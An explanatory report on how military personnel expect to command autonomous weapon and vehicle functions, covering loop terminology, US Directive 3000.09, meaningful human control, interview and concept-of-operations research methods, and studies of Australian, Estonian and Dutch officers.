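# How military personnel expect to command autonomous functions and capabilities

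## What it means to command an autonomous function

An autonomous function is a task, such as navigation or target recognition, that a machine performs without human input at each step. Armed forces already use many of them. A drone may hold its course after it loses its radio link, and a ship's gun may fire at an incoming missile before a sailor could press a button. As such functions spread, soldiers, pilots and commanders have to decide which tasks to hand over, and researchers have begun to ask them how they expect to command these functions. Many respondents had never used the machine they were asked about, so their answers depend a good deal on what they took words like "autonomous", "control" and "in the loop" to mean. Armies and researchers do not always use those words in the same sense.

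Much of the demand for autonomous functions comes from shortages of people and weak radio links. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small piloted drone takes three to six people. They include a pilot who flies the drone through its onboard camera, someone who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to engage. If jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most of these drones fall or drift away. Software that navigates or recognises targets eases both problems, and the paper says it is already routine in Ukraine.

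### Command, control and the single function

Command is the authority to direct forces toward a mission, and control is the means of steering and monitoring them. In an ordinary unit the two are so closely linked that armies abbreviate them together as C2. When a machine does some of its own steering, its commander keeps the authority to direct it but gives up some of the control.

In an imaginary example, a company commander wants to know whether enemy trucks use a certain road. She orders the operator of an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV) armed with a machine gun to have the vehicle on a hill above the road by dawn and to keep it west of a stream. The operator marks the hill and the stream on a tablet. The vehicle plans a route, steers around the trees and stops at the top. Its camera software then marks a truck on the operator's screen. The gun fires only after the operator, with the commander's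 permission, chooses that truck and orders fire.

The commander held command throughout. Most of the control over driving passed to software, within limits the operator had drawn, while people kept control of the gun. The vehicle's autonomous function is driving, but an officer who hears only "autonomous combat vehicle" may well think of the gun instead. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) warns against treating a whole system as autonomous because one part of it is. It calls for anyone who uses the word "autonomous" to specify which functions it covers, how far the autonomy of each one extends, and how its limits work in practice. For the imaginary vehicle, the answer would be that only driving is autonomous, only west of the stream, and that an operator can stop the vehicle from the tablet.

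### Where the human stands

The usual shorthand for human involvement is a position relative to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop supervises and can stop the action. When humans are out of the loop, nobody takes part after activation.

People often apply these labels to whole systems, but the labels fit individual functions better. Suppose engineers add a small interceptor to the vehicle to shoot down anti-tank missiles, which arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Different labels would then apply to the same operator, depending on the function.

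| Function of the imaginary vehicle | Position of the human | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, with a working radio link | On the loop | Watches the map and can halt the vehicle |
| Driving, after jamming cuts the link | Out of the loop | Nothing until the link returns |
| Firing the machine gun | In the loop | Chooses the target and orders fire |
| Shooting down an incoming missile | On the loop | Switches the interceptor on and can switch it off |

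The operator's position can change without anyone choosing to change it, since enemy jamming alone can move them from supervising the driving to taking no part in it. The label is also a poor guide to how much influence the operator has. An operator who is "on the loop" for the vehicle has minutes to step in as it drives slowly uphill. The same operator is also "on the loop" for the interceptor, but has no time to veto a particular shot and can at most prevent the next one.

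Navies have used this second kind of supervision for decades. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen describes the Phalanx and the Goalkeeper, ship-defence guns developed in the 1970s without artificial intelligence. The crew switches the gun on and sets limits, such as the speed and angle of approach of a possible threat. The gun then searches for, tracks and fires at anything that matches the profile, including friendly objects. Sailors supervise it in real time and can physically disable it.

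### How officers already delegate

Armies delegated decisions long before they used software. Under mission command, a commander states the intent and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. For example, a commander might tell a lieutenant to take a bridge by noon so that tanks can cross, with two platoons available and the village on the far bank off limits. The lieutenant decides how to take the bridge. If the tanks turn north and no longer need it, a good lieutenant recognizes that the order has lost its purpose and either reports back or acts on the larger aim.

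Suppose a commander orders an autonomous vehicle to watch a road from a hill. Her order can set a place, a deadline and a boundary, as an order to a lieutenant would, but the vehicle does not understand the reason for it. Annett and Giordano hold that present systems cannot accurately interpret intent or give moral weight to the consequences they project, and therefore want human command to remain able to intervene at every level. The vehicle will keep watching the road after the commander no longer needs it watched. The limits she states beforehand therefore matter more than they would with a lieutenant, who can use his own judgment to fill gaps in an order.

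For the use of force there is a more formal tool. Air defence units work under one of three weapons control statuses, which a commander can set for an area or a period and change with a single word:

- *Weapons hold*: crews fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.
- *Weapons tight*: crews fire only at targets that they have positively identified as hostile.
- *Weapons free*: crews fire at any target that they have not positively identified as friendly.

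Each step from weapons hold to weapons tight to weapons free moves a decision down the chain of command. The step from weapons tight to weapons free also lets units fire on aircraft that nobody can identify. Commanders loosen the status when they worry more about missing an attacker than about firing on their own side.

The statuses carry over to machines only in part. The vehicle's machine gun, which fires on order, works under something like weapons hold. The Phalanx, which engages whatever fits its profile without establishing that it is hostile, is closer to weapons free within a very small envelope. However, a status governs what the shooter may engage, while a loop position describes whether a person can approve or stop the engagement, so a supervised gun could run under either weapons tight or weapons free. "Positively identified" also means something different when a recognition program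 reports a match above some threshold than when a trained crew looks through a sight, so a commander who puts a machine on weapons tight is relying on whoever set the threshold.

### The definition in Directive 3000.09

Most of the literature cites the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". In the first version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out in November 2012, the definition ended with "a human operator". Removing "human" changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

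The department treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The software in such a weapon may still find a truck, track it, identify it, alert the operator to it, time the shot and guide the round to it, as long as a person selected that truck. A specific group is something such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator can therefore select four tanks on the north road, but a model of tank is not a specific group, so a weapon sent into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

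The department counts "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop before unacceptable damage occurs, as a kind of autonomous weapon. Schraagen stresses that an override option does not make an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons as having a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons as having a human out of the loop.

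Under this scheme, the imaginary vehicle's machine gun is semi-autonomous and its interceptor is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The department normally requires three senior officials to review and approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to do so again before fielding. Neither of the vehicle's weapons would need this review, because the department exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against objects rather than people. If software let the machine gun pick its own targets, the gun would need the review unless the deputy secretary waived it for urgent military need. If the vehicle carried no weapons, the directive would not apply, even if the vehicle drove itself.

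NATO's terminology database, which Schraagen compares with the American text, defines autonomy in general as a system's ability to function without outside intervention, within programmed parameters and toward desired goals, based on acquired knowledge and an evolving awareness of the situation. This definition does not mention targets, so the vehicle's driving could well count as autonomy, while an American official would call the armed vehicle semi-autonomous because of its gun. Two officers who hold the same view could therefore give opposite answers to the question "Would you accept an autonomous vehicle in your unit?"

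Even specialists are inconsistent about what counts as autonomous. Bondar and Mande write that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and some pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. They also want to widen the American definition to include software that assigns targets to many weapons at once. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans.

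In another much-quoted phrase, the directive requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". The phrase does not require anyone to approve each shot, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) makes clear that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. A commander might exercise the required judgment before launch, by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. The department also requires a weapon to break off an engagement or obtain new instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander and operator intended, a safeguard that resembles the limits in a mission order.

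This wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update the directive. Within a week of the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask how the department would guard against a revision that curtailed human judgment over force. As of early December 2026, the 2023 text was the latest publicly known version. It could have been revised without an announcement, since the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April without public disclosure, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

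### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners more often speak of meaningful human control, the requirement that humans keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon's use to be responsible for it. Few people object to the general idea, but there is disagreement about how much understanding and influence is enough, and about the stage of a weapon's life at which a person must exercise control.

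Operators launch a loitering munition such as the Harpy toward an area, where it circles until it detects an enemy radar and dives into it. They choose the area, which they may know well, and the class of target, but they do not know which radar it will hit. Schraagen argues that all machine autonomy is "bounded" in this way by parameters that people set, and that these bounds make meaningful human control possible. The argument is weak where time passes between setting the bounds and the strike, because the operators cannot know who will be near the radar by then. Annett and Giordano would give machines more latitude in sorting intelligence but demand immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. They accept that this takes time, and think the delay allows better discernment.

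Yet an operator who has four seconds to view a grainy image of a truck in a red box may formally approve the shot but understand less about the attack than an officer who planned a Harpy launch over two days. Having a human in the loop therefore does not guarantee meaningful control, which is arguably sometimes possible even when the human is out of the loop.

Governments were still sharply divided when United Nations talks in Geneva ended on 6 March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Several states had pressed for binding language requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control" throughout a weapon's life. "Context-appropriate" leaves open much the same question as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

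### Why the expectations of users matter

Whatever the rules eventually require, much of the control people exercise will depend on the individual commander and operator at the time. The US Department of Defense requires that a weapon's controls show trained operators which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, and that operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements cannot ensure that operators look at the display or use the switch at the right moment.

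The first choice is whether to deploy the machine at all. A company commander who expects the vehicle to get stuck, or to give away her position, will leave it in the motor pool. If she sends it out but expects trouble, she may tell two soldiers to watch every metre of its route, which saves the unit no labour. An operator who expects no trouble looks away too soon, or fires at a truck because the software marked it. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when there is reason to doubt it.

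Overriding is harder still, because the operator has to interpret behaviour that nobody ordered step by step. If the vehicle turns left halfway up the hill, away from the obvious track, it may have detected a ditch, or a sensor may have failed. The operator has a few seconds to decide whether to take over, based on little more than an idea of how the vehicle normally behaves. The department's definition of a failure covers "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, so a working machine can count as a failure if its operator believes it is broken.

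Expectations also matter before there is a machine to operate. The American services must develop employment concepts, doctrine and training as part of designing these weapons. The officers who write them have to assume what a crew will hand over and what it will insist on keeping, and crews will be the first to discover any mistakes in those assumptions.

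## How researchers ask about systems that do not exist yet

If one officer accepts an autonomous supply vehicle and another refuses it, they may disagree about autonomy, or they may have pictured different machines. Once an army has the vehicle in service, researchers can ask both officers about the same machine, but by then changing its design costs far more.

To get answers earlier, researchers give every respondent the same structured, written description of a system that may not exist yet, then ask about it. This capability description states what the system does, where, under whose orders and within what limits.

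### A one-page description, as an illustration

The vehicle below is imaginary, and so are its figures. A real description would probably add a drawing and a map.

| Line | What the officer reads |
|---|---|
| Function | Carries up to 300 kg of water, ammunition and medical supplies. Plans its own route and drives it. Has no weapons. |
| Setting | Tracks and open woodland between the company's supply point and its forward platoons, up to 6 km, by day or night. |
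| Limits | Stays inside a corridor that a person has drawn on the map. Stops for anyone within ten metres. |
| Who orders it | The company's supply sergeant enters the destination. |
| Who can stop it | The supply sergeant, from a tablet. |
| If the link fails | The vehicle stops where it is and waits. |
| Reliability | In trials it completed nine journeys in ten without help. |

An interviewer might then put these questions to a company commander:

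- How do your platoons get their supplies now, and what goes wrong?
- Would you send this vehicle to your left-hand platoon tonight? What would you want to know first?
- Who should be able to change its destination after it has left?
- It has stopped halfway with ammunition aboard, and nobody can reach it by radio. What happens next, and who decides?

The commander might answer that the platoon leader waiting for the load must also be able to stop the vehicle, because a machine that halts beside his position could reveal the position. This answer gives an engineer both a requirement (a second person with a stop button) and the reason for it.

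Changing one line of the scenario, so that the vehicle carries on to its destination if the link fails, changes what the commander has to decide. In the first version, a lost link leaves a stranded load, and she has to decide who may risk soldiers to fetch it. In the second, nobody can withdraw the sergeant's last order once the link is lost. If the platoon has pulled back in the meantime, the vehicle delivers ammunition to whoever now holds the ground. The commander has to say whether a sergeant may start a journey that nobody can cancel or whether that needs her own approval, and after how many hours the order should lapse. The vehicle and most of its software could be identical in both versions. An interviewer who leaves the line out will still get an answer about authority, but will not know which version the commander had in mind.

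A one-page description leaves out most of the war around the vehicle, which some researchers also describe. *AInception scenario and storylines*, from the Norwegian defence research institute FFI, follows two countries and their partners from peacetime through crisis to armed conflict. Six storylines along that timeline describe military forces in particular tactical situations, with each side's aims and the friendly side's equipment. FFI lists getting assessments from military experts as one use of the material. The drawback of the extra detail is that an officer may judge whether the war is plausible instead of judging the machine.

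### A guide to the interview

Even with a good description of the system, an interview can go badly, because experts tend to talk in generalities and most people find it hard to say what they would need from a partner they have never worked with. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) sets out an interview procedure to address this, developed at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the American government. The guide is for specialists who turn what users say into requirements for a new system, and it assumes a 90-minute interview.

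The interviewer begins the first half hour by describing the future system. McDermott and colleagues tell interviewers to write a brief, standard summary of what it would do and how people would interact with it, detailed enough for the expert to imagine using it. Their example is a planning tool for army battalion staff. A planner lays out the plan on a digital map, and the software simulates it, predicts outcomes, flags changes in information the commander has marked as critical, and lets the staff compare progress with the plan. The interviewer then asks how the expert would work with this autonomy as a partner, and what their main goals and concerns would be.

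Next the interviewer asks about the expert's current job. The expert writes down three to five main tasks on a large sheet of paper and says which are hardest to think through. They explain how they use present automation and where it falls short, and the interviewer listens for ways its use differs from what its designers intended. The interviewer then uses a shortened form of the critical decision method, a technique for reconstructing a real incident in which someone needed their expertise. The interviewer asks about a time when communications were poor, or when the expert had too much to do or lacked the information for a decision. Because the expert lived through the incident, their account provides evidence that no description can supply.

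The interviewer spends the remaining hour on what the guide calls a knowledge audit, a set of questions that ask for short, concrete examples of expert judgment. Some are directly about the machine, such as what the expert would want it to report while it works, or which system failures worry them most. Others are about people. For example, the interviewer asks which part of the job would make the expert most uneasy if a newcomer took it over, as an indirect way to learn what they would hesitate to give to software. Near the end, the interviewer asks what the expert would like an intelligent robot like C-3PO from *Star Wars* to do, and then what they would not want it to do. McDermott and colleagues advise listening for the conditions people attach, as in "that would be great, as long as". Those conditions are probably the most useful part of the interview for anyone interested in delegation.

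Afterwards the researchers sort the answers under ten themes. "Observability", for example, means that people can see what the machine is doing, and "directability" means that they can redirect or stop it. In the interviews about the battalion tool, one expert asked whether the software's estimates of travel time allowed for units moving across country instead of by road. The researchers noted this under observability. Another expert did not want the whole staff to be alerted when a change to the orders concerned only the artillery or intelligence section. Designers can act on remarks like these even if only one person made them.

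The guide sets a minimum of three to five experts for each role, so a system with a pilot, a co-pilot and a mission manager needs at least nine interviews. Nine people can reveal a need that the engineers missed, but they cannot establish how common a view is. Even if eight of them agreed, all eight might come from the same squadron and be reacting to the same bad experience.

Parts of the procedure also bias the answers. McDermott and colleagues instruct interviewers to reassure the expert that autonomy will not replace them, and the standard summary of the battalion tool ends with the same promise. This may put the expert at ease, but armies want autonomous functions largely because they are short of people. A crew therefore has good grounds to expect that a machine will take some of its posts, and an interviewer who has just ruled that out is unlikely to hear much about it. The definition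 of directability assumes that humans are ultimately accountable and must therefore be able to override the machine. Most officers may well agree, but researchers who start from that assumption cannot treat the agreement as a finding. The guide also lets interviewers choose between "autonomy", "automation" and "automated partner". These terms suggest different machines, which makes a fixed description even more necessary.

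### Concepts of operations for robotic swarms

A concept of operations, or ConOps, describes how people and a planned system would work together to reach a goal. It is broader than a capability description and usually stays in use longer. Researchers at VTT, the Technical Research Centre of Finland, have spent years developing such concepts for swarms, groups of robots that coordinate their actions among themselves. Their 2017 paper *Concept of operations development for autonomous and semi-autonomous swarm of robotic vehicles* describes a ConOps as a set of documents, illustrations and animations that present a system's characteristics and intended use from its users' viewpoint.

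*Concept of Operations as a boundary object for knowledge sharing* (Laarni, Koskinen and Väätänen, 2022) develops a concept of operations (ConOps) for a military swarm of robotic vehicles, to show how different branches of the armed forces could deploy the swarm. A boundary object is something that groups with different interests can all work with, though each understands it differently. For instance, if a ConOps states that a swarm searches a harbour, an engineer reads this as a requirement for the software, an officer as a task that somebody must order, and a procurement official as something a supplier has to demonstrate. When the three discuss the sentence, they find out where their ideas of the swarm differ. Laarni and colleagues want developers to keep the ConOps up to date throughout the system's life. *Concept of Operations as Epistemic Object* (Jones LeDoux, Lee and colleagues, 2024)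 likewise starts from the observation that large collaborations have to discover how a new system should work while they are creating it.

VTT's researchers consulted the Finnish Defence Forces on a second military concept. *Development of a Concept of Operations for a Counter-Swarm Scenario* (2022) describes a defender using a drone swarm to protect a target from an attacking swarm. The researchers drafted a preliminary concept from simulator work and from discussions and interviews with Finnish military experts. It covers, among other things, how the two swarms deploy and how people monitor and supervise the fight. A simulator is useful for studying a system that does not exist yet because experts can watch two swarms meet on a screen and object to specific details.

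The concept grew out of a project for the Finnish defence ministry. The project, reported in *CounterSwarm* (2021), aimed to test whether the best affordable defence against a swarm is another swarm. The researchers took the idea from nature, where the species that best resist an attack by social insects are other social insects. Both sides organise themselves with incomplete information and no central control. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Finnish study simulates use of drone swarms as effective counter measure*, the project found that a war between drone swarms could be technically possible in about five to ten years, though bad weather might limit it.

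The lack of central control helps the swarm but makes it harder to command, since the commander may be able to launch and watch it but not redirect an individual drone during a fight. Military experts can say whether they would accept that. They are less likely to say they would prefer more guns, because the scenario already has the defender using a swarm. A related VTT paper, *Development of a Concept of Operations for Autonomous Systems*, treats operators and robots as one "joint cognitive system" in which their tasks complement each other. Designers may find that a sensible aim, but an officer who doubts that the tasks complement each other has to dispute the paper's premise.

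Researchers can also involve experts earlier, by having them invent the situations. Clark, Naiseh and colleagues, in *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, held a workshop with 11 professional operators and designers of uncrewed vehicles, who defined three scenarios. The organisers combined these into a single use case, with objectives, communication needs and stages of operation, for others to test designs against. The participants chose what mattered, so the researchers' assumptions had less influence. But merging three scenarios into one removes some of the differences between them. A ConOps used as evidence has the same weakness, because the finished text records what everyone involved could accept. If one of five colonels objected to a paragraph and the drafters reworded it, a later reader sees only the new version. To learn what individual officers expect, researchers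 need the interview notes as well as the ConOps.

The Finnish work continues on a larger scale. Insta's *EU-funded project SWARM‑C3 launches* (June 2025) announced a three-year project, with money from the European Defence Fund, to develop a concept for the command and control of swarms on land, at sea and in the air. DotOcean's *Kick-Off meeting SWARM-C3* lists five organisations from four countries, with VTT as coordinator, and names command structures and human-machine interaction among the main subjects. VTT says the purpose is the ethical use of swarms in defensive operations.

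### Twenty-seven experts in four groups

A ConOps combines many contributions and rarely shows who made each one. Cook and Smallman (2013), by contrast, kept their groups of experts separate in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* and built each round of interviews on the results of the previous one. They worked at Pacific Science & Engineering, a research company in San Diego, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. The Department of Defense expected that one person with automated tools would eventually replace the two or three who then operated a single uncrewed vehicle, and would supervise several vehicles on several missions. Nobody could yet describe that job from experience, but Cook and Smallman reasoned that the core tasks would remain even if the methods changed, and that current operators knew those tasks well.

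Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts over four months in 2012. The first was a specialist in uncrewed boats recruited through a Navy exercise, and the next five came from a military test site. These six corrected a draft chart of the work, with a row for each role, such as vehicle operator, sensor operator and mission commander, and columns for monitoring, detecting problems, assessing them and deciding what to do. The researchers made the draft from sticky notes on butcher paper so it would look unfinished and people would feel free to rearrange it.

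The researchers took the corrected chart to 13 experts at a commercial drone company. The experts placed each task on a five-step scale from human to machine, which the interviewers first explained using supermarket self-checkouts as an example. The table shows the scale for one task, spotting abnormal readings from the vehicle. The last column restates each step in human-in-the-loop terms.

| Step | Who picks out the abnormal readings | Position of the human |
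|---|---|---|
| Fully human | A person watches all the readings | Does the task directly |
| Human delegated | Software flags every value out of range, and a person decides which matter | In the loop |
| Human supervised | Software flags a selection, and a person approves or dismisses each alert | In the loop |
| Nearly autonomous | Software decides which values matter, and a person has a limited time to dismiss an alert | On the loop |
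| Fully autonomous | Software decides, and nobody can review or dismiss the result | Out of the loop |

The label "human supervised" suggests a person on the loop, but on this scale the person still approves each item. Respondents who saw only the labels could easily have placed a task one step away from where they meant to, so the written explanation of each step was important.

The experts used highlighters to colour in the chart twice, once for present practice and once for the ideal division of work about 20 years later. They marked the vast majority of present tasks as fully human, including everything the mission commander did. For the future, they used the whole scale, and they expected automation to help a great deal with detecting and assessing problems in vehicles and sensors. They wanted more human involvement in choosing a course of action and in most of the commander's work,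 and more human approval as events became more critical.

Cook and Smallman then took the detection tasks to eight instructors at a large US Air Force training centre for drone crews, and asked what a supervisor would need to know about problems that software had found. The instructors consistently wanted to see a problem's general type and severity at once. They were content to look up other details, such as its exact duration, when needed.

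In the interviews, operators also said that existing displays served them poorly. Some wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to remember starting values. One said, "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds". Pilots of the Reaper, a large armed drone, received an alert when the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft was in a mode that gave priority to speed and would correct itself. At other times a lever in the control station was not fully forward, and the aircraft would not recover unless the pilot acted. The alert was the same in both cases, so the pilot had to search other displays for the cause. One pilot with one aircraft can manage that, but a supervisor with six aircraft might have several such alerts at once. Cook and Smallman concluded that supervisors need displays that show a trend away from normal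 early enough to act on, and the context that explains it.

The study's most solid findings are those on displays, which rest on problems that operators had met in their work. The division of future tasks is weaker evidence. It comes from only 13 of the 27 participants, all employees of the drone company, which presumably had an interest in automation. Cook and Smallman did not have the Air Force instructors repeat the exercise. Studying the groups in sequence let them get further with each group's limited time, but an early mistake could affect every later stage, and no group checked another's answers.

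The instructions also shaped the result. Cook and Smallman asked the experts to assume dramatically improved automation and told them that a human supervisor would always be critical. They also gave them criteria for placing each task, including whether failure could cause death or injury. When the experts asked for more human approval in critical events, they were partly applying a criterion they had been given. Cook and Smallman acknowledge that current users cannot definitively envision the future supervisor's job and have little experience of trusting automation. They did not ask the experts to design the displays because their earlier research had found people's intuitions about displays unreliable. Because the study concerned monitoring and responding to problems, it does not address who should authorise the use of a weapon.

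### Letting respondents choose the words

Cook and Smallman's experts had to fit their views to a scale that someone else had written. In the repertory grid technique, which the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955, respondents rate a fixed set of examples on scales they supply themselves. An interviewer presents three examples and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, a person might pair the cat and the dog because they make suitable pets. The resulting scale, from suitable as a pet to unsuitable, is called a "construct". The interviewer presents new sets of three until the person has no new constructs to offer. The person then rates every example on every construct from 1 to 5. Researchers can compare the resulting grids of numbers even though each person has used their own words.

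Three researchers applied the technique to meaningful human control between March and May 2024, in two-hour interviews with 12 specialists from the Netherlands and Australia. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering or artificial intelligence, three in philosophy and only one in the military. The interviewers read out descriptions of eight systems, including an ordinary car, the Reaper, a radar-seeking loitering munition like the Harpy, and a computer virus that nobody can call back after its release. Others were hypothetical, such as a tiny drone that uses facial recognition to find and kill one person.

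The 12 specialists produced 156 constructs between them. The researchers merged 111 of these by hand into 17 common ones, which most often concerned autonomy, destructiveness, the moment at which people exercise control, and whether the system has a physical body. Another 26 came from one person each, and the rest were too unclear to use. No construct appeared in all 12 grids. To measure the overlap, the researchers took each pair of specialists and divided the number of constructs the two shared by the number that either had used:

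overlap of A and B = (constructs in both A and B) / (constructs in A or B or both)

The overlap between two people's constructs averaged 0.1755 over all pairs. Two people who each named ten constructs and had three in common would score 3/17, or about 0.18. Several specialists also used the same labels, such as "trust" and "training", but rated the same machines quite differently on them. If a questionnaire had asked the 12 specialists how far they trusted a system, they would have understood the question in several different ways.

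The researchers added one scale of their own, from morally permissible to morally wrong, and answers varied widely. The discussion afterwards revealed that participants had filled gaps in the descriptions with different assumptions. Some condemned the face-recognising drone because they thought its recognition was unreliable, while others saw no basic difference between it and the radar-seeking munition. Participants said they often needed to know how the developers had tested an algorithm and under what conditions people would use it. Apparent moral disagreement may therefore be partly disagreement about facts that the descriptions left out. The materials also brought in associations from films, since the researchers took the small drone from *Slaughterbots*, a film about killer drones, and introduced a robot teammate with a clip from a *Terminator* film.

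These interviews had only one military participant, so they cannot show what armed forces think. They do show how much specialists can disagree about the same eight systems, and the technique would work equally well with officers. A researcher studying supply could give officers eight ways of moving ammunition, from a soldier with a rucksack to a vehicle that nobody can recall, and find out whether the officers sort these by autonomy or care more about something else, such as noise.

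### What a description takes for granted

Reliability is the assumption most likely to go unnoticed. The imaginary resupply vehicle completes nine journeys in ten. If it makes four journeys a night and failures are independent, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so somebody has to deal with a stranded vehicle roughly one night in three. A commander who reads that figure will probably want a recovery plan and a say in which loads go by machine. If she reads only that the vehicle is dependable, she may never raise either point. Her answer would then apply only to a machine that works, and a reader who forgets this could mistake her answer for confidence in the machine the army eventually buys.

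Smaller choices of wording can matter too. "The sergeant supervises the vehicle" suggests that someone is watching, while "the sergeant can stop the vehicle from a tablet" leaves open whether anyone is. An interviewer can deal with some of this by changing one line of the description mid-interview and asking the commander whether her answer changes, and why. This brings out her reasons well, but she knows what changed and may adjust her answer to seem consistent. To measure the effect of each line, researchers need many more people and a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies the description's features.

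However the description of the vehicle is worded, the commander's answers cannot show what she would actually do. She may say that she would let the vehicle run unattended, then send two soldiers after it the first time it is late. Researchers can observe such behavior without building the vehicle by using the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Interviewers can only approximate this by asking her at the end what she assumed about the vehicle that was not in the description. If she thought it could tell a wounded soldier from a fallen log, the interviewer needs to go back over her earlier answers with her and add a line about this to the description before the next officer reads it.

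## Interviews with army officers

Researchers have interviewed military personnel in Australia, Estonia and the Netherlands about autonomous systems. All three countries have small armies and expect to fight beside larger allies, so they have good reason to want machines that could make up for a shortage of soldiers.

### Who took part

Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one civilian expert for *From Tools to Teammates* between August and November 2020. The army's research centre funded and published the study. The researchers chose officers from joint and army headquarters and from divisions, brigades and units, because Australian officers had described a cultural divide between headquarters staff and those serving with troops. The ranks ran from major to major general, but 13 of the 17 officers were lieutenant colonels. The three most senior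 officers spoke under their own names, which may have made them more careful. One of them, Major General Mick Ryan, had published a study of human-machine teaming in 2018.

The interviews, too, were about human-machine teaming, in which people and autonomous systems divide a task and adjust to each other. Neads and colleagues limited the topic to the decade up to 2030. They wanted to know what officers believed automation could do, how those beliefs might affect its use in command and control, and what automation would mean for how the army organises itself. In describing their method, they do not mention giving the officers a common description of a system, and the officers' remarks range from planning software to swarms.

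The Estonian interviews were part of iMUGS, a European Commission project on uncrewed ground vehicles. A research group linked to the Estonian Military Academy conducted them from July to September 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pekarev first reported the results in *Attitudes of military personnel towards unmanned ground vehicles (UGV)* (2023) and compared them with the views of ordinary citizens in a doctoral dissertation, *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (2024). Pekarev, who had been a commander, staff officer and legal adviser, also helped write the questions.

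The group interviewed 18 people selected by set criteria. Fourteen were officers, from second lieutenant to lieutenant general, two were non-commissioned officers and two were civil servants. Eight knew something about operating a UGV, from a training course or from serving in a unit that used them. The other ten had no thorough knowledge of robotics or artificial intelligence. The interviews lasted about an hour, and nearly all took place face to face. They followed 21 open questions that the interviewees had not seen in advance, on topics including the autonomy of weapons, accountability for an algorithm's decisions and a possible ban.

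The interviewers left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined to avoid suggesting ideas to the officers, and encouraged them to treat the two words as synonyms. This kept the discussion open, but each officer could have had a different kind of machine in mind.

*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025) dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. Schipper wanted to find out whether an academic framework for human oversight would work in the Royal Netherlands Army, and so examined three policy documents and interviewed 11 people in operational, legal and technical roles connected with that army. The interviews were semi-structured, so the interviewer had a list of questions but could depart from it.

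*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* is a master's thesis submitted to Radboud University in August 2025. University examiners assess a thesis, but it does not go through a journal's independent review. A single student interpreted all the answers, and on average fewer than four people represent each of the three kinds of role. The thesis is still useful because most writing on the ethics of these weapons is theoretical or international in scope, and few researchers have asked how a particular army would apply the principles.

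Two councils that advise the Dutch government define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it begins. A weapon that its operator can halt mid-attack therefore falls outside the Dutch definition, although it counts as autonomous under the American directive. Schipper chose a broader academic definition, which allows for a human in, on or out of the loop.

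### More fighting power, or more work

The Australian officers mainly hoped to get more fighting power from the same number of people. One thought that teaming could give a battlegroup, a force built around a battalion, the combat power of a present-day brigade. The army's planners similarly imagined that an infantry company of about 100 soldiers with robots would match a present-day battlegroup.

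Weight also mattered to the officers, who described their army as light infantry that fights abroad and has to move its equipment over long distances. A cavalry officer argued that no medium-weight crewed vehicle could survive in battle, so an army had to choose between vehicles of 30 tonnes or more and ones that an aircraft could lift. A vehicle without a crew needs less armour, so it could be both light and well armed. Neads and colleagues add that this would require industry to replace lost vehicles quickly and cheaply.

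Officers also saw uses for software in headquarters. It could assess supply needs, terrain, weather and travel times faster than a staff can, which would let commanders prepare for more contingencies. It could also test plans in simulated battles, and one officer called testing plans the army's biggest weakness in planning. Another called quicker decisions "the big win".

The Estonian interviewees expected less of autonomous systems. Some thought that a machine, which does not get tired or frightened, might identify certain targets more reliably than an exhausted soldier. Machines might also be simpler to command, since nobody has to motivate them, and a robot might be better at securing a position. But the interviewees generally preferred to spend money on conventional equipment instead of expensive new technology. They also expected autonomous systems to need more people than traditional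 forces do, partly because commanders would want extra technicians and legal advisers to interpret what the machines were doing.

The two groups therefore differed on one of the main reasons for buying the machines. However, not all the Australians were convinced that the machines would save labour. Some expected software to make part of the headquarters staff redundant, while others pointed out that somebody would have to maintain the software.

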